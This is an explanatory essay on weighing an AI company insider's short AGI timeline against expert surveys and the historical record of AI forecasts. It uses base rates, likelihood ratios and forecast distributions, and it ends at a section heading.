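# How to weigh an AI insider's short AGI timeline against past forecasts and expert surveys

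## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. Forecasts of its arrival range from next year to some time after 2100. People who work at frontier companies, which build the most capable models, tend to give earlier dates than surveyed experts do. These insiders have seen evidence that outsiders have not, and they often cannot share it. How much should one insider's forecast change the forecast of someone who has only the public evidence?

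Suppose that in December 2026 an acquaintance at a frontier AI company says there is a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2029, but that the main reasons are confidential.

Two public facts give reason to doubt a short timeline. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI specialists and proven forecasters, the median expert put AGI at 2050, assuming it comes this century. Since the field's early decades, researchers have also predicted human-level machines within a generation, and the first of those deadlines passed long ago.

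An insider who gives no reasons for a forecast may be honest but unable to share the evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent time inside Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely publish their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The report also weakens the acquaintance's case, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were as unsure of it as the evaluators were.

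The acquaintance is not alone in expecting AGI soon. In November, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group with no frontier models of its own, published even shorter timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They named METR's assessment as the biggest single reason for their shift, so these outsiders are relying partly on evidence they cannot inspect either.

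People who face this kind of disagreement without a method tend to side with whoever spoke last. Abram admits to this in Tsvi's *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate between the two about AGI dates. Abram's median time to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) was either decades or single-digit years, depending on which colleagues Abram had just talked with.

### The inside view and the outside view

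The most useful distinction for this problem comes from a textbook that took far longer to write than expected. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls assembling a team in Israel in the 1970s to design a high-school course on judgment and decision making. The team included experienced teachers, some of his students and Seymour Fox, a dean of education and an expert on curriculum development. After about a year they had an outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to hand a finished draft to the Ministry of Education. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

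He then asked Fox how other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished. Of those that did, he could think of none that took less than seven years or more than ten. When Kahneman asked how this team compared, Fox said it was slightly below average.

They carried on regardless. The book took eight years and nobody ever used it.

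The figures are consistent across Kahneman's retellings. An older version by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, which *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* quotes at length, dates the meeting to 1976 and gives the same range, expressed as 18 to 30 months. It also makes clear that the seven to ten years were counted from the point the team had already reached. The story is weak evidence because it covers one project and relies on one expert's recollection of others, and Kahneman himself called the close match between the forecast and the eight years a fluke.

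Fox wrote down about two years, like everyone else, even though he knew the statistics that made that estimate absurd. In *A Short Course in Thinking About Thinking*, Kahneman (2007) rejected an audience member's suggestion that Fox had been tactful. Fox had never connected what he knew about other teams with what he expected of his own.

The inside view is an estimate based on the details of the case at hand, such as how many chapters of a book are written and how many are left, while the outside view is based on how similar cases turned out. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, called these the "internal" and "external" approaches and linked the first to case data and the second to base-rate data. For a publisher considering a new novel, case data is what they know about its author, style and plot, and base-rate data is what they know about how novels sell. Kahneman and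 Tversky argued that people rely on case data even when it is scanty and unreliable.

Their explanation of why plans run late is partly arithmetic. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather stays good. Each failure is unlikely, but many are possible. With ten independent hazards at 7% each, the chance of avoiding all ten is 0.93^10, or about 48%. A planner who looks at the hazards one by one sees nothing to worry about. Adding slack seldom corrects the error, because the padded estimate stays too close to the original.

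Kahneman and Tversky also observed that knowing a case in detail, or being intensely involved in it, can keep people from seeing the relevance of other cases. An AI company's employee fits this description. Their access is a reason to take their forecast seriously, but also a reason to suspect that it overlooks relevant cases.

### Base rates, odds and likelihood ratios

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the present one, and a base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that set. Fox's reference class was other teams writing a curriculum from scratch, and his base rate for finishing was 60%.

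The reference class is easy to choose for curriculum teams, but most forecasts could belong to several classes with different base rates. Kahneman and Tversky gave the example of a publisher predicting a book's sales, where the class might be other books by that author, books on the same topic, or hardcover novels in general. A broad class provides plenty of data, but the books in it may not resemble the new one much. Narrowing the class leaves closer matches but few of them, and the new book's sales may fall outside their range. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that some questions have hardly any relevant class, such as the date of an effective cure for leukemia. The date of AGI seems to be that sort of question, since there are no previous AGIs to compare it with.

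They had a partial remedy, which was to predict a different quantity. Nobody can sensibly compare the costs of development projects in different technologies, but their percentage cost overruns are comparable because overruns reflect how realistic planners are. The same remedy works for AGI forecasts. We have no base rate for when AGI will arrive, but we have at least the beginnings of one for how forecasts like the insider's, from similar people, compare with what happened.

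A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a class of similar cases. A starting probability, which statisticians call a prior, is the probability a person assigns to the claim before considering the insider's report. Kahneman and Tversky carefully distinguished the two. The distinction matters for AGI because the public evidence in December 2026 includes a lot of information about this particular case, such as what released models can do and how fast they are improving. All of that belongs in the starting probability, and the insider's report should count only for what it adds to the public evidence.

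Odds make the addition easy. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a 60% chance is 60 to 40, or 1.5. The likelihood ratio measures a piece of evidence: how probable that evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false. The rule is a multiplication:

new odds = starting odds × likelihood ratio

In the textbook example, someone outside the team who wants to know whether it will ever finish could start from Fox's 60%. A team member then says, "We'll get there." To use invented numbers, members of teams that go on to finish might say this 95% of the time, and members of teams that never finish, one year in and still keen, might say it 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06, so the odds go from 1.5 to 1.58 and the probability from 60% to 61%. The remark raises the estimate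 by only one percentage point, even though the member is sincere and well informed about the project.

Suppose the member says instead that the ministry has accepted a complete draft of half the book. If 60% of successful teams could truthfully report that at this stage and only 10% of failing ones could, the likelihood ratio is 6. The odds rise to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. The ratio depends on how much less often failing teams would make the same report, and the speaker's confidence matters only if it changes that ratio.

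### A timeline is a distribution

In discussions of AI, a person's "timeline" usually means a single year. More precisely, it is a probability distribution over the years in which AGI might arrive, including some probability that it never does. The survey median of 2050 comes from such a distribution. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does come by then, a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives roughly a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039. An expert with that timeline would consider AGI in the 2030s early but not astonishing.

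The acquaintance gave one point on a probability curve, a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2029, and the rest of the curve could take very different shapes. One insider who gives that figure may think that present methods will lead to AGI with at most a short delay, so most of the remaining probability falls in the early 2030s. Another may think that present methods will either succeed by 2029 or stall for decades. If AGI has not arrived by January 2030, the first would still expect it soon, while the second would think it might not come during their career.

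Readers can also confuse the most likely year with the median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) named *AI 2027*, their scenario of rapid AI development, after the year they thought most likely for AGI to arrive. Readers took the title as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027, and seven months later the forecasters added a note that their medians had been somewhat later. A forecaster can consider 2027 the most likely single year and still put most of the probability on later years, because there are so many of them.

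A forecast of this sort is also hard to refute. Suppose the acquaintance gives a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2029 and a sceptic gives 5%. If AGI arrives by then, the outcome favours the acquaintance by 50 to 5, a likelihood ratio of 10. If it doesn't, the outcome favours the sceptic by only 95 to 50, a ratio of 1.9. Waiting until the end of 2029 and seeing no AGI would therefore be only weak evidence against the acquaintance's judgment.

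### Two quick answers

Most people who hear the acquaintance's forecast will reach for one of two responses.

Dismissing an insider's forecast with "Ignore it, they always say that" amounts to giving it a likelihood ratio of 1, which assumes that people at AI companies would be just as likely to talk this way if AGI were not close. This view has some merit. By April 2025, as Kokotajlo and colleagues noted, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, so a similar prediction from an employee is unsurprising and carries little information.

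But dismissing the insider because "they always say that" also assumes that they are always wrong, and lately they have not been. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored various groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have a proven record in forecasting tournaments, expected slower progress than occurred, as did the public and, to a lesser degree, AI experts. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. In a survey from December 2024, AI researchers' median date for AI to solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. These are forecasts of benchmarks, revenue and mathematics over short periods, and nobody has shown that the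 same pattern holds for AGI over three years, but they are enough to rule out treating the insider's timeline as uninformative.

The dismissal also has a structural defect. AGI has not arrived in any past year, so a person who relies on that record alone will give the same answer every year, including the last one before it arrives. Kahneman and Tversky considered a similar complaint, that their methods would almost never predict an exceptional outcome. They replied that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptions only by raising many false alarms, which is not worth it in most situations. That is surely right for a publisher with hundreds of manuscripts, but less obviously right for a one-time event that people would want to prepare for.

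Believing the claim because the acquaintance has seen the models is a mistake in the other direction. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by a careers-advice organisation, lists the best visibility into the next generation of AI as a strength of company leaders' forecasts and an unclear definition as a weakness. But seeing the next generation of models gives perhaps a year of foresight, and the claim covers three years. To adopt the acquaintance's 50% outright, a listener has to assume that the private evidence bears on all three years, that the acquaintance has interpreted it correctly where METR found several possible interpretations, and that the acquaintance has already accounted for how such forecasts usually turn out, which Fox had not done even though he was the expert.

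Moving from 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, to 50% requires a likelihood ratio of 9, which is a strong assumption. It means that insiders would be nine times as likely to give this report if AGI were within three years as they would be if it were not. That is possible, but it needs an argument beyond the insider's job title. The sensible likelihood ratio is probably above 1 but well below what would justify adopting the insider's forecast outright.

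Finding it takes several steps, and the order matters. The listener first establishes what the acquaintance means by AGI, by what date they expect it, and with what probability. The next step is to set a starting probability from public evidence and write it down before the acquaintance's 50% can anchor it. Kahneman collected his slips of paper before the discussion for much the same reason. The listener then judges how much this person could know, and how this forecast, among all those that insiders hold, came to reach them. Only after that does the listener combine the starting probability with the acquaintance's forecast, and revise the result as new evidence comes in.

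## Pinning down what the insider is forecasting

In February 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, then working at OpenAI, wrote that he expected to need some money within three years, "because that's about when we get to 50% chance of AGI." The remark appears in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), which lists his forecasts back to 2018. The acquaintance says almost the same thing, word for word. The remark leaves out what he would have counted as AGI, how likely he thought 2025 was compared with 2035, and how much he was relying on things he had seen at work. The listener can ask an acquaintance about these, and most of the answers give away nothing confidential.

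### Which event

OpenAI has defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra reported in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that Dean Ball thought Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. She disagreed. Someone with Ball's standard would say AGI already exists, so we can't tell from the word alone what the acquaintance expects by 2029.

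An employee of an AI company who predicts AGI could have at least four events in mind. The nearest is probably automated coding. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) sets that threshold at the point where a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Another is automated AI research, which also requires choosing which ideas to test and interpreting the results. A third is AI that does nearly all cognitive work, which means matching skilled people in every other profession too. A fourth is a wider economic effect, which depends on factories, robots and enough chips.

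Each of these comes in degrees. In a later issue of Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguished adequacy, where AI can make some progress in a field without any humans, from parity, where losing the AI would slow the field more than losing the humans. Supremacy is a further stage, where the humans only get in the way. Cotra warned that for anyone whose timeline is a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median.

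Ryan Greenblatt's published forecasts suggest that the date depends far more on which fields AI must match humans in than on how strictly parity is defined. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt gave a 30% chance of parity in AI research by the end of 2028, and 26% for a stricter version in which firing every human would slow research by only about 5%. Greenblatt's median for parity in AI research was early 2031, but for parity in everything needed to build AI and win wars, including mining, construction and manufacturing, it was late 2034. Cotra's medians for roughly the same two milestones were early 2030 and mid-2032. Both forecasters gave these dates in spring 2026 and would probably give earlier ones now. Still, the gap of two to four years between the milestones is about as long as the acquaintance's whole timeline.

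However, subtracting one median from another exaggerates the wait. Greenblatt's medians for research parity and for AI that beats top experts in every important field of remote work were about 3.5 years apart, but Greenblatt expected the second event to follow the first by only about 1.75 years if the first came before 2035. The medians are further apart because each step has some chance of taking very long, and these chances add up. Suppose two successive steps each take a median of three years, with a constant chance of completion per unit of time. The median time to finish both is about 7.3 years, which is 4.3 years after the median for the first step, even though the second step has a median of three years.

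The acquaintance should also say whether the AI only has to exist or must also be widely used. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt tried to make Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" precise enough to test, and noted that it could come true with a system Anthropic never released. An AI able to do most remote office jobs might also lack the computing power to do them all at once. Employment figures could therefore look ordinary for some time after the forecast came true.

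The acquaintance's forecast may also assume that nobody slows AI down. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the professional forecasters Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that their supplementary materials had implied that their forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, when some of them were assuming there would be none. They now forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If the acquaintance is doing the same, a listener who wants to know what will happen has to lower the probability. For example, if there is a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out AGI by 2029, the acquaintance's 50% becomes 40%.

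### Which date

Several newspapers later repeated the confusion over the most likely year in *AI 2027*. According to AI Futures Project, when the scenario came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031. After the group built a new forecasting model, the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared its output, run with median settings, with the old most likely year of 2027. The Guardian ran a headline saying that a leading expert had delayed the timeline. Kokotajlo's median had moved later, to December 2030, but measuring from 2027 instead of 2028 made the delay look about a year longer than it was. The papers also attributed the default figure on the model's website to Kokotajlo, but it came from Lifland's settings. AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had not reported its old medians very prominently.

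An "as early as" date commits the speaker to even less. Greenblatt found that Anthropic had described the same expectation in several ways. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", but allowed that it might take much longer. Anthropic cited that essay in a blog post saying "we expect" it in late 2026 or early 2027. In its submission to the US government, the company went back to "could", but also said that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which Greenblatt read as perhaps an 80% chance before January 2029. To interpret Anthropic's forecast, Greenblatt had to pick a probability and settled on 50% by early 2027. A listener can avoid this guesswork by asking the acquaintance for a probability.

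Some dates are goals rather than forecasts. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the company could completely fail to meet that goal. Employees who hear such a date every week may start to repeat it as their own expectation.

### From one number to a curve

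"50% within three years" becomes a full distribution once the listener assumes a constant yearly chance, h. The chance that AGI fails to arrive in three successive years is then

(1 − h)³ = 0.5, so h = 1 − 0.5^(1/3) ≈ 0.21

or about 21% a year. Counting from the end of 2026, the chance of AGI is 21% by the end of 2027, 37% by the end of 2028 and 50% by the end of 2029. It reaches 75% at the end of 2032 and 90% at the end of 2036. The most likely single year on this curve is 2027, because AGI can arrive in a later year only if it hasn't arrived before.

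The curve also shows how much the forecast depends on the definition. Suppose the acquaintance's 50% turns out to refer to automated AI research, and AGI follows after Greenblatt's 1.75 years. AGI by the end of 2029 then requires automated research by about March 2028, which has a 25% chance on the curve. The change in definition alone halves the forecast, although this is a rough calculation because the delay could be much shorter or longer.

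Assuming a constant chance each year is a decent first guess. Under that assumption, Greenblatt's median of early 2031 for research parity implies about a 33% chance by the end of 2028, and Greenblatt gave 30%. The assumption can be less accurate for later dates. In the August update by Lifland and colleagues, Brendan Halstead put the chance of automated coding at 60% by January 2030. A constant yearly chance would raise that to 90% by January 2035, but Halstead gave 80%, which leaves twice as much probability for later dates.

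A probability for a later date would show whether the acquaintance expects a short delay or a long stall if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2029. 90% by the end of 2032 implies a yearly chance of about 42% after 2029, while only 60% by the end of 2036 implies about 3%. Asking about an earlier date also helps, because someone who has seen the next model may know that 21% is far too high for 2027.

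### What the forecast rests on

"Confidential reasons" might be test results from an unreleased model, internal data on trends, a research plan or the mood among colleagues. The acquaintance can usually say which kind without revealing the contents. Test results are directly relevant to what AI will be able to do over the next year or so. A plan is evidence that capable people think an approach is worth trying, but much weaker evidence that it will work.

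Internal data can be less reliable than it sounds. Kokotajlo's forecast in the August update drew on surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated how much AI sped up their coding, and their estimates rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. But the first figure was a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool, and the second was a geometric mean. Kokotajlo also thought the employees were probably overestimating, and put the true speed-up at about 2 times. The trend may well be real, but much of the data is people's impressions of their own work.

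The people around a forecaster can influence a forecast without anyone noticing. In mid-2024, Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2038 to 2035. AI Futures Project records that he later couldn't remember why, but thought it was at least partly because he had been spending time with people who had shorter timelines. The listener should therefore ask whether the acquaintance's 50% is their own estimate or takes colleagues' views into account.

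In a 2019 forum debate about secrecy and AI timelines, one participant suggested that a forecaster with confidential reasons could publish their whole probability distribution and say how much of the reasoning behind it they were withholding. For example, 60% might be technical views they wouldn't share, and 40% base rates and similar arguments they would. The participant saw very little downside to this. Another was warier, because knowing that a secret exists can help others find it. They said the Soviet Union copied the Space Shuttle because the official American justification made no sense, which led the Soviets to conclude that there was a hidden one. That worry seems minor in the acquaintance's case, since every frontier company already assumes that its rivals have unreleased models.

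A share of one's reasoning is hard to use in a calculation, though. A more useful question is what probability the acquaintance would give on public evidence alone. If the answer is 35%, the private evidence has moved the acquaintance's odds from 0.54 to 1, a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. People are bad at imagining that they don't know something, so the figure will be rough, and the listener needn't accept it. But it separates the effect of the private evidence from what the acquaintance already believed, and 1.9 is far below the ratio of 9 needed to move a listener from 10% to 50%.

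### Which nearer events to ask about

To check the acquaintance's forecast before 2030, the best test is an event that the acquaintance expects and outsiders don't. Greenblatt wanted such predictions from Anthropic but found few, so in Redwood Research's post he worked backwards from the company's date for powerful AI, March 2027. He estimated that to meet that date, AI would have to be speeding up research engineers about fivefold by September 2026 and doing virtually all of their work by December.

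Amodei had made one nearer-term prediction, that AI would soon write 90% of code. Greenblatt thought this a poor test because lines of code are a weak measure of useful output. Anthropic's employees reported a speed-up of only 20–40% even though AI probably already wrote most of the code they committed.

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) recommend turning a loose claim into its most reasonable testable version. They warn against weakening claims we like or strengthening claims we dislike. Suppose the acquaintance says that "2027 will be wild". A sceptic might take this as a prediction of mass unemployment by the end of the year, which will almost certainly fail, while a sympathetic listener might settle for "some impressive models", which can't fail. Armstrong and Sotala also suggest drawing out hidden assumptions, including ones the forecaster never consciously made.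 The acquaintance may be assuming that AI will keep speeding up AI research, which an outsider can check before 2029.

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 offer a convenient format. As Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) explains, Cotra chose two tasks in each of five areas, an easier one that AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. In logistics, the tasks were organising a child's birthday party and organising a wedding for 100 guests. But the wording of one harder task, writing a paper fit for a top journal, caused trouble. By August AI had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, but several people doubted that it could explain the results well enough to write the paper. Whoever sets the test should decide beforehand whether the mathematics alone would count.

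### The opening claim, filled in

The speed of AI research is a good test for the acquaintance. Lifland and colleagues report METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI progress is running at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. A much higher estimate next year would surprise most outsiders. The acquaintance and the answers below are invented. If a real insider declines a question, the listener should leave that entry blank.

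| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Event | AI that matches or beats skilled people at nearly all cognitive work |
| Does it have to be in use? | No, one company has to have it, released or not |
| Date and probability | 50% by the end of 2029, as a median |
| Other points on the curve | 10% by the end of 2027; 80% by the end of 2036 |
| Implied yearly chance | 10% in 2027, about 25% in 2028 and 2029, about 12% from 2030 to 2036 |
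| Conditions | No pause longer than six months, whether by law or by agreement |
| Confidential evidence | Test results from an unreleased model and internal measurements of research speed |
| Probability on public evidence alone | 35% |
| Whose estimate is it? | The acquaintance's own, though most close colleagues say something similar |
| Nearer event | By the end of 2027, an outside evaluator's central estimate puts AI progress at a frontier company at four or more times its historical rate |
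| Probability of the nearer event | Acquaintance 60%, listener 20% |

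## What the record of past AI forecasts shows

The founders of AI research were the insiders of their day. They wrote the first programs that did anything resembling thought, and several of them expected human-level machines within a few decades. People who say that AI forecasters have always been too early are usually thinking of these forecasts.

### The founders' forecasts

In a 1957 lecture written with Allen Newell, Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the lecture at length. Simon's fourth prediction was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs "or of qualitative statements", which made it hard to get wrong. He and Newell had inside knowledge,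 because they and a colleague had written a program that found its own proofs of theorems. Simon also admitted that there were still very few successful programs of this kind.

The chess prediction came true after forty years instead of ten, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In emails with Rapaport a year later, Simon called all four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again (Rapaport and Simon 1998). He had a point about what computers would eventually do, but someone planning for 2029 also needs the date to be right.

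None of the four predictions was about AGI. Simon came closer in 1960, when he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original sources of many early forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, thought Simon might not have meant human-level AI. Simon had gone on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as those in rough surroundings. Muehlhauser's reading seems generous to Simon, since people would have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines were better at all of them.

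Marvin Minsky, another founder, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33, and died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote more firmly that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. He probably did not make the bolder forecast often attributed to him, that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human was three to eight years away. Darrach (1970) quoted him as saying so in *Life* magazine, but Minsky denied it, and Muehlhauser gives other reasons to doubt the article, which misnamed Alan Turing "Ronald".

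Other well-informed people disagreed at the time. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and took part in the 1956 Dartmouth conference that began the field, wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines outsmarting people was "a long way in the future", if it ever came up. At a 1961 panel discussion, Minsky and John McCarthy failed to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who admitted he was no expert on computers. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait for their predictions to come true, and whether he would live that long.

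Muehlhauser guesses that he might have been swept up in the optimism after fewer than 15 hours of study, if he had mostly talked to people like Simon and Minsky. He thinks that after more than 40 hours he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. A listener whose only contact in the field is the acquaintance is in the same position as Muehlhauser in the first case.

### Michie's survey

In 1972 Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected them to take longer. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace 2015), from the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, puts the median answer at 50 years, or 2022, which was further ahead than in almost every survey since. The questionnaire seems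 to have offered no option between 20 and 50 years, so some of those who chose 50 may have had 35 in mind. Still, 63 people answered, while the standard database of AI forecasts had only eleven other predictions from before 1980.

How accurate these forecasts were depends on when AGI arrives. For each forecast, the table below divides the actual wait by the predicted wait, first assuming AGI arrives in 2029, the acquaintance's median, and then in 2050, the median expert's date in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. It counts Minsky's generation as 25 years and includes the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1962 guessed 1978 and by 1970 had moved his guess to about 1994.

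| Forecast | Predicted wait (years) | True wait ÷ predicted wait, AGI in 2029 | True wait ÷ predicted wait, AGI in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1960 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Good, 1962 | 16 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| Minsky, 1967 | 25 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Good, 1970 | 24 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Michie's median respondent, 1972 | 50 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

If the acquaintance is right, the median computer scientist of 1972 was off by seven years on a fifty-year forecast, which would be remarkably good. The famous forecasters did much worse on either date.

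Later forecasts show a similar but smaller gap. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compares several surveys with public statements by similar kinds of people. About half of the surveys gave later dates than the statements, and the overall difference was roughly a decade. AI Impacts had expected this, because people with exciting views are more likely to announce them. The acquaintance also volunteered a forecast, and colleagues with less exciting forecasts may not have shared theirs.

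### Ninety-five forecasts

The phrase "always twenty years away" gets much of its credibility from a 2012 study by Armstrong and Sotala. The study used a database of 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had collected by searching the literature back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. He used the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, the stated year if they gave it a 50% probability, and the median expert's date for a group. If a forecast was for slightly weaker or superhuman AI, he left the date unchanged. He had to use judgement for vaguer phrases such as "within thirty years", which could mean a range starting now or a deadline. AI Impacts noted that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could be recorded fifty years apart under this method, though the speakers probably meant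 much the same thing.

Armstrong and Sotala compared 62 forecasts they classed as expert with 33 they classed as non-expert. Of the expert forecasts, 21 (34%) predicted AI in 16 to 25 years, as did 13 (39%) of the non-expert ones. Fifteen forecasts had already failed, and their mix of short and long timelines was much like that of the rest. They saw no sign that expertise improved the forecasts.

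They also tested the theory that people predict AGI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 forecasts for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 put AGI within five years of it. AI Impacts later found almost no correlation (−0.017) between a forecaster's age and the number of years they expected to wait for AGI. These results don't support the theory, though people often use it to mock short timelines.

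It is an exaggeration to say that forecasts "always" put human-level AI about 25 years away. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, wrote that forecasts tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so" whenever one asks. A third of the forecasts do cluster in a ten-year window, but the other two thirds fall outside it, and Armstrong and Sotala themselves called this weak evidence that experts prefer that range. The database is also sparse for some decades. According to Muehlhauser, its compilers found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from between 1971 and 1992. Most researchers seem to have stopped giving dates after the early disappointments.

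The 95 forecasts were also not 95 separate opinions. The list included Michie's survey twice, each time as a single entry, just like one person's remark. AI Impacts removed surveys, duplicates and forecasts that the same person had repeated within ten years, then added a few missing ones, which left 65. Muehlhauser found that 18 of these came from a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and 23 came from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012.

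### The misread column

The comparison between experts and non-experts turned out to be a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explained that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. It did have a column marked "expert authority", one of eight that recorded how people had arrived at their dates. The label seems to have meant that a forecaster gave no argument beyond expert intuition, either their own or someone else's. It applied to 62 forecasts, the same as the supposed number of experts.

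So an AI researcher who built a model could count as a non-expert, and a journalist who quoted researchers could count as an expert. The AI theorist Marcus Hutter was among the non-experts, and Darrach, who wrote the *Life* article, was among the experts. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, Good and a few others were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made this error.

Armstrong then grouped the forecasters by occupation. Among AGI researchers, who were working explicitly towards general intelligence, 54% of forecasts were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers, 47% among futurists, and 13% among everyone else. Half of the last group's forecasts were for more than 75 years ahead. Armstrong called the data incredibly sparse. For forecasts made since 2000, AI Impacts could compare only 13 AGI researchers with 16 other AI researchers.

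AI Impacts' corrected figures are more useful for judging insiders than the original ones. In forecasts since 2000, the median date was 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers. AGI researchers may have given earlier dates because optimists are more likely to choose that work, but those dates could still prove more accurate. If AGI arrives in 2029, the AGI researchers' median will have been four years too late and the other researchers' 22 years too late.

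### What a failed forecast proves

Until AGI arrives, every forecast whose date has passed is wrong, however good the forecaster was. Suppose that AGI will arrive in 2040 and that two groups of a hundred people try to predict the date. The careful group spreads its forecasts evenly from 2015 to 2064, so it is about right on average. The careless group chooses dates between 1970 and 2019. By the end of 2026, 24 of the careful forecasts and all 100 of the careless ones have expired. Every expired forecast in both groups has failed, so the failure rate can't show which group was more careful.

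The share of all forecasts that have expired is more informative, at 24% for one group and 100% for the other. Calculating it requires counting the forecasts that are still open, which people who collect failed forecasts rarely do. When Armstrong and Sotala wrote, 15 of the 95 forecasts in their database had failed. The median forecast date was 2030, so about half are still open in December 2026.

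The failures also have a common cause, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. If fifteen people expected AGI by 2000, the fact that it didn't come made all fifteen wrong at once, and they may well have reasoned alike. Their errors are weaker evidence against AGI forecasts than fifteen wrong election calls would be against a pundit. The blog Astral Codex Ten makes a related complaint about arguments from past false alarms: one failed prediction proves only that such predictions can fail. Most people who hear the insider's forecast probably know that already.

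Armstrong and Sotala also suggested that recent forecasters were probably making the same mistakes as earlier ones, because the failed forecasts resembled the whole set. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* shows why this doesn't follow. In a simplified version of its example, equal numbers of people in 1980, 1990 and 2000 forecast AGI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, all three batches of ten-year forecasts have failed, but only two of the twenty-year batches and one of the thirty-year batches have. Ten-year forecasts make up half of the failures but only a third of the whole set, even though people's forecasting habits haven't changed. So if the failures in a real database resemble the whole set, later forecasters must have made fewer long-range forecasts than earlier ones.

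AI Impacts also compared forecasts from before and after 2000 directly and found them much alike, which weakens this mildly good news about recent forecasts. The exceptions were six forecasts from before 1980. All six gave a shorter wait than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

Half a century later, still few forecasts can be scored. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

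### Always twenty years away

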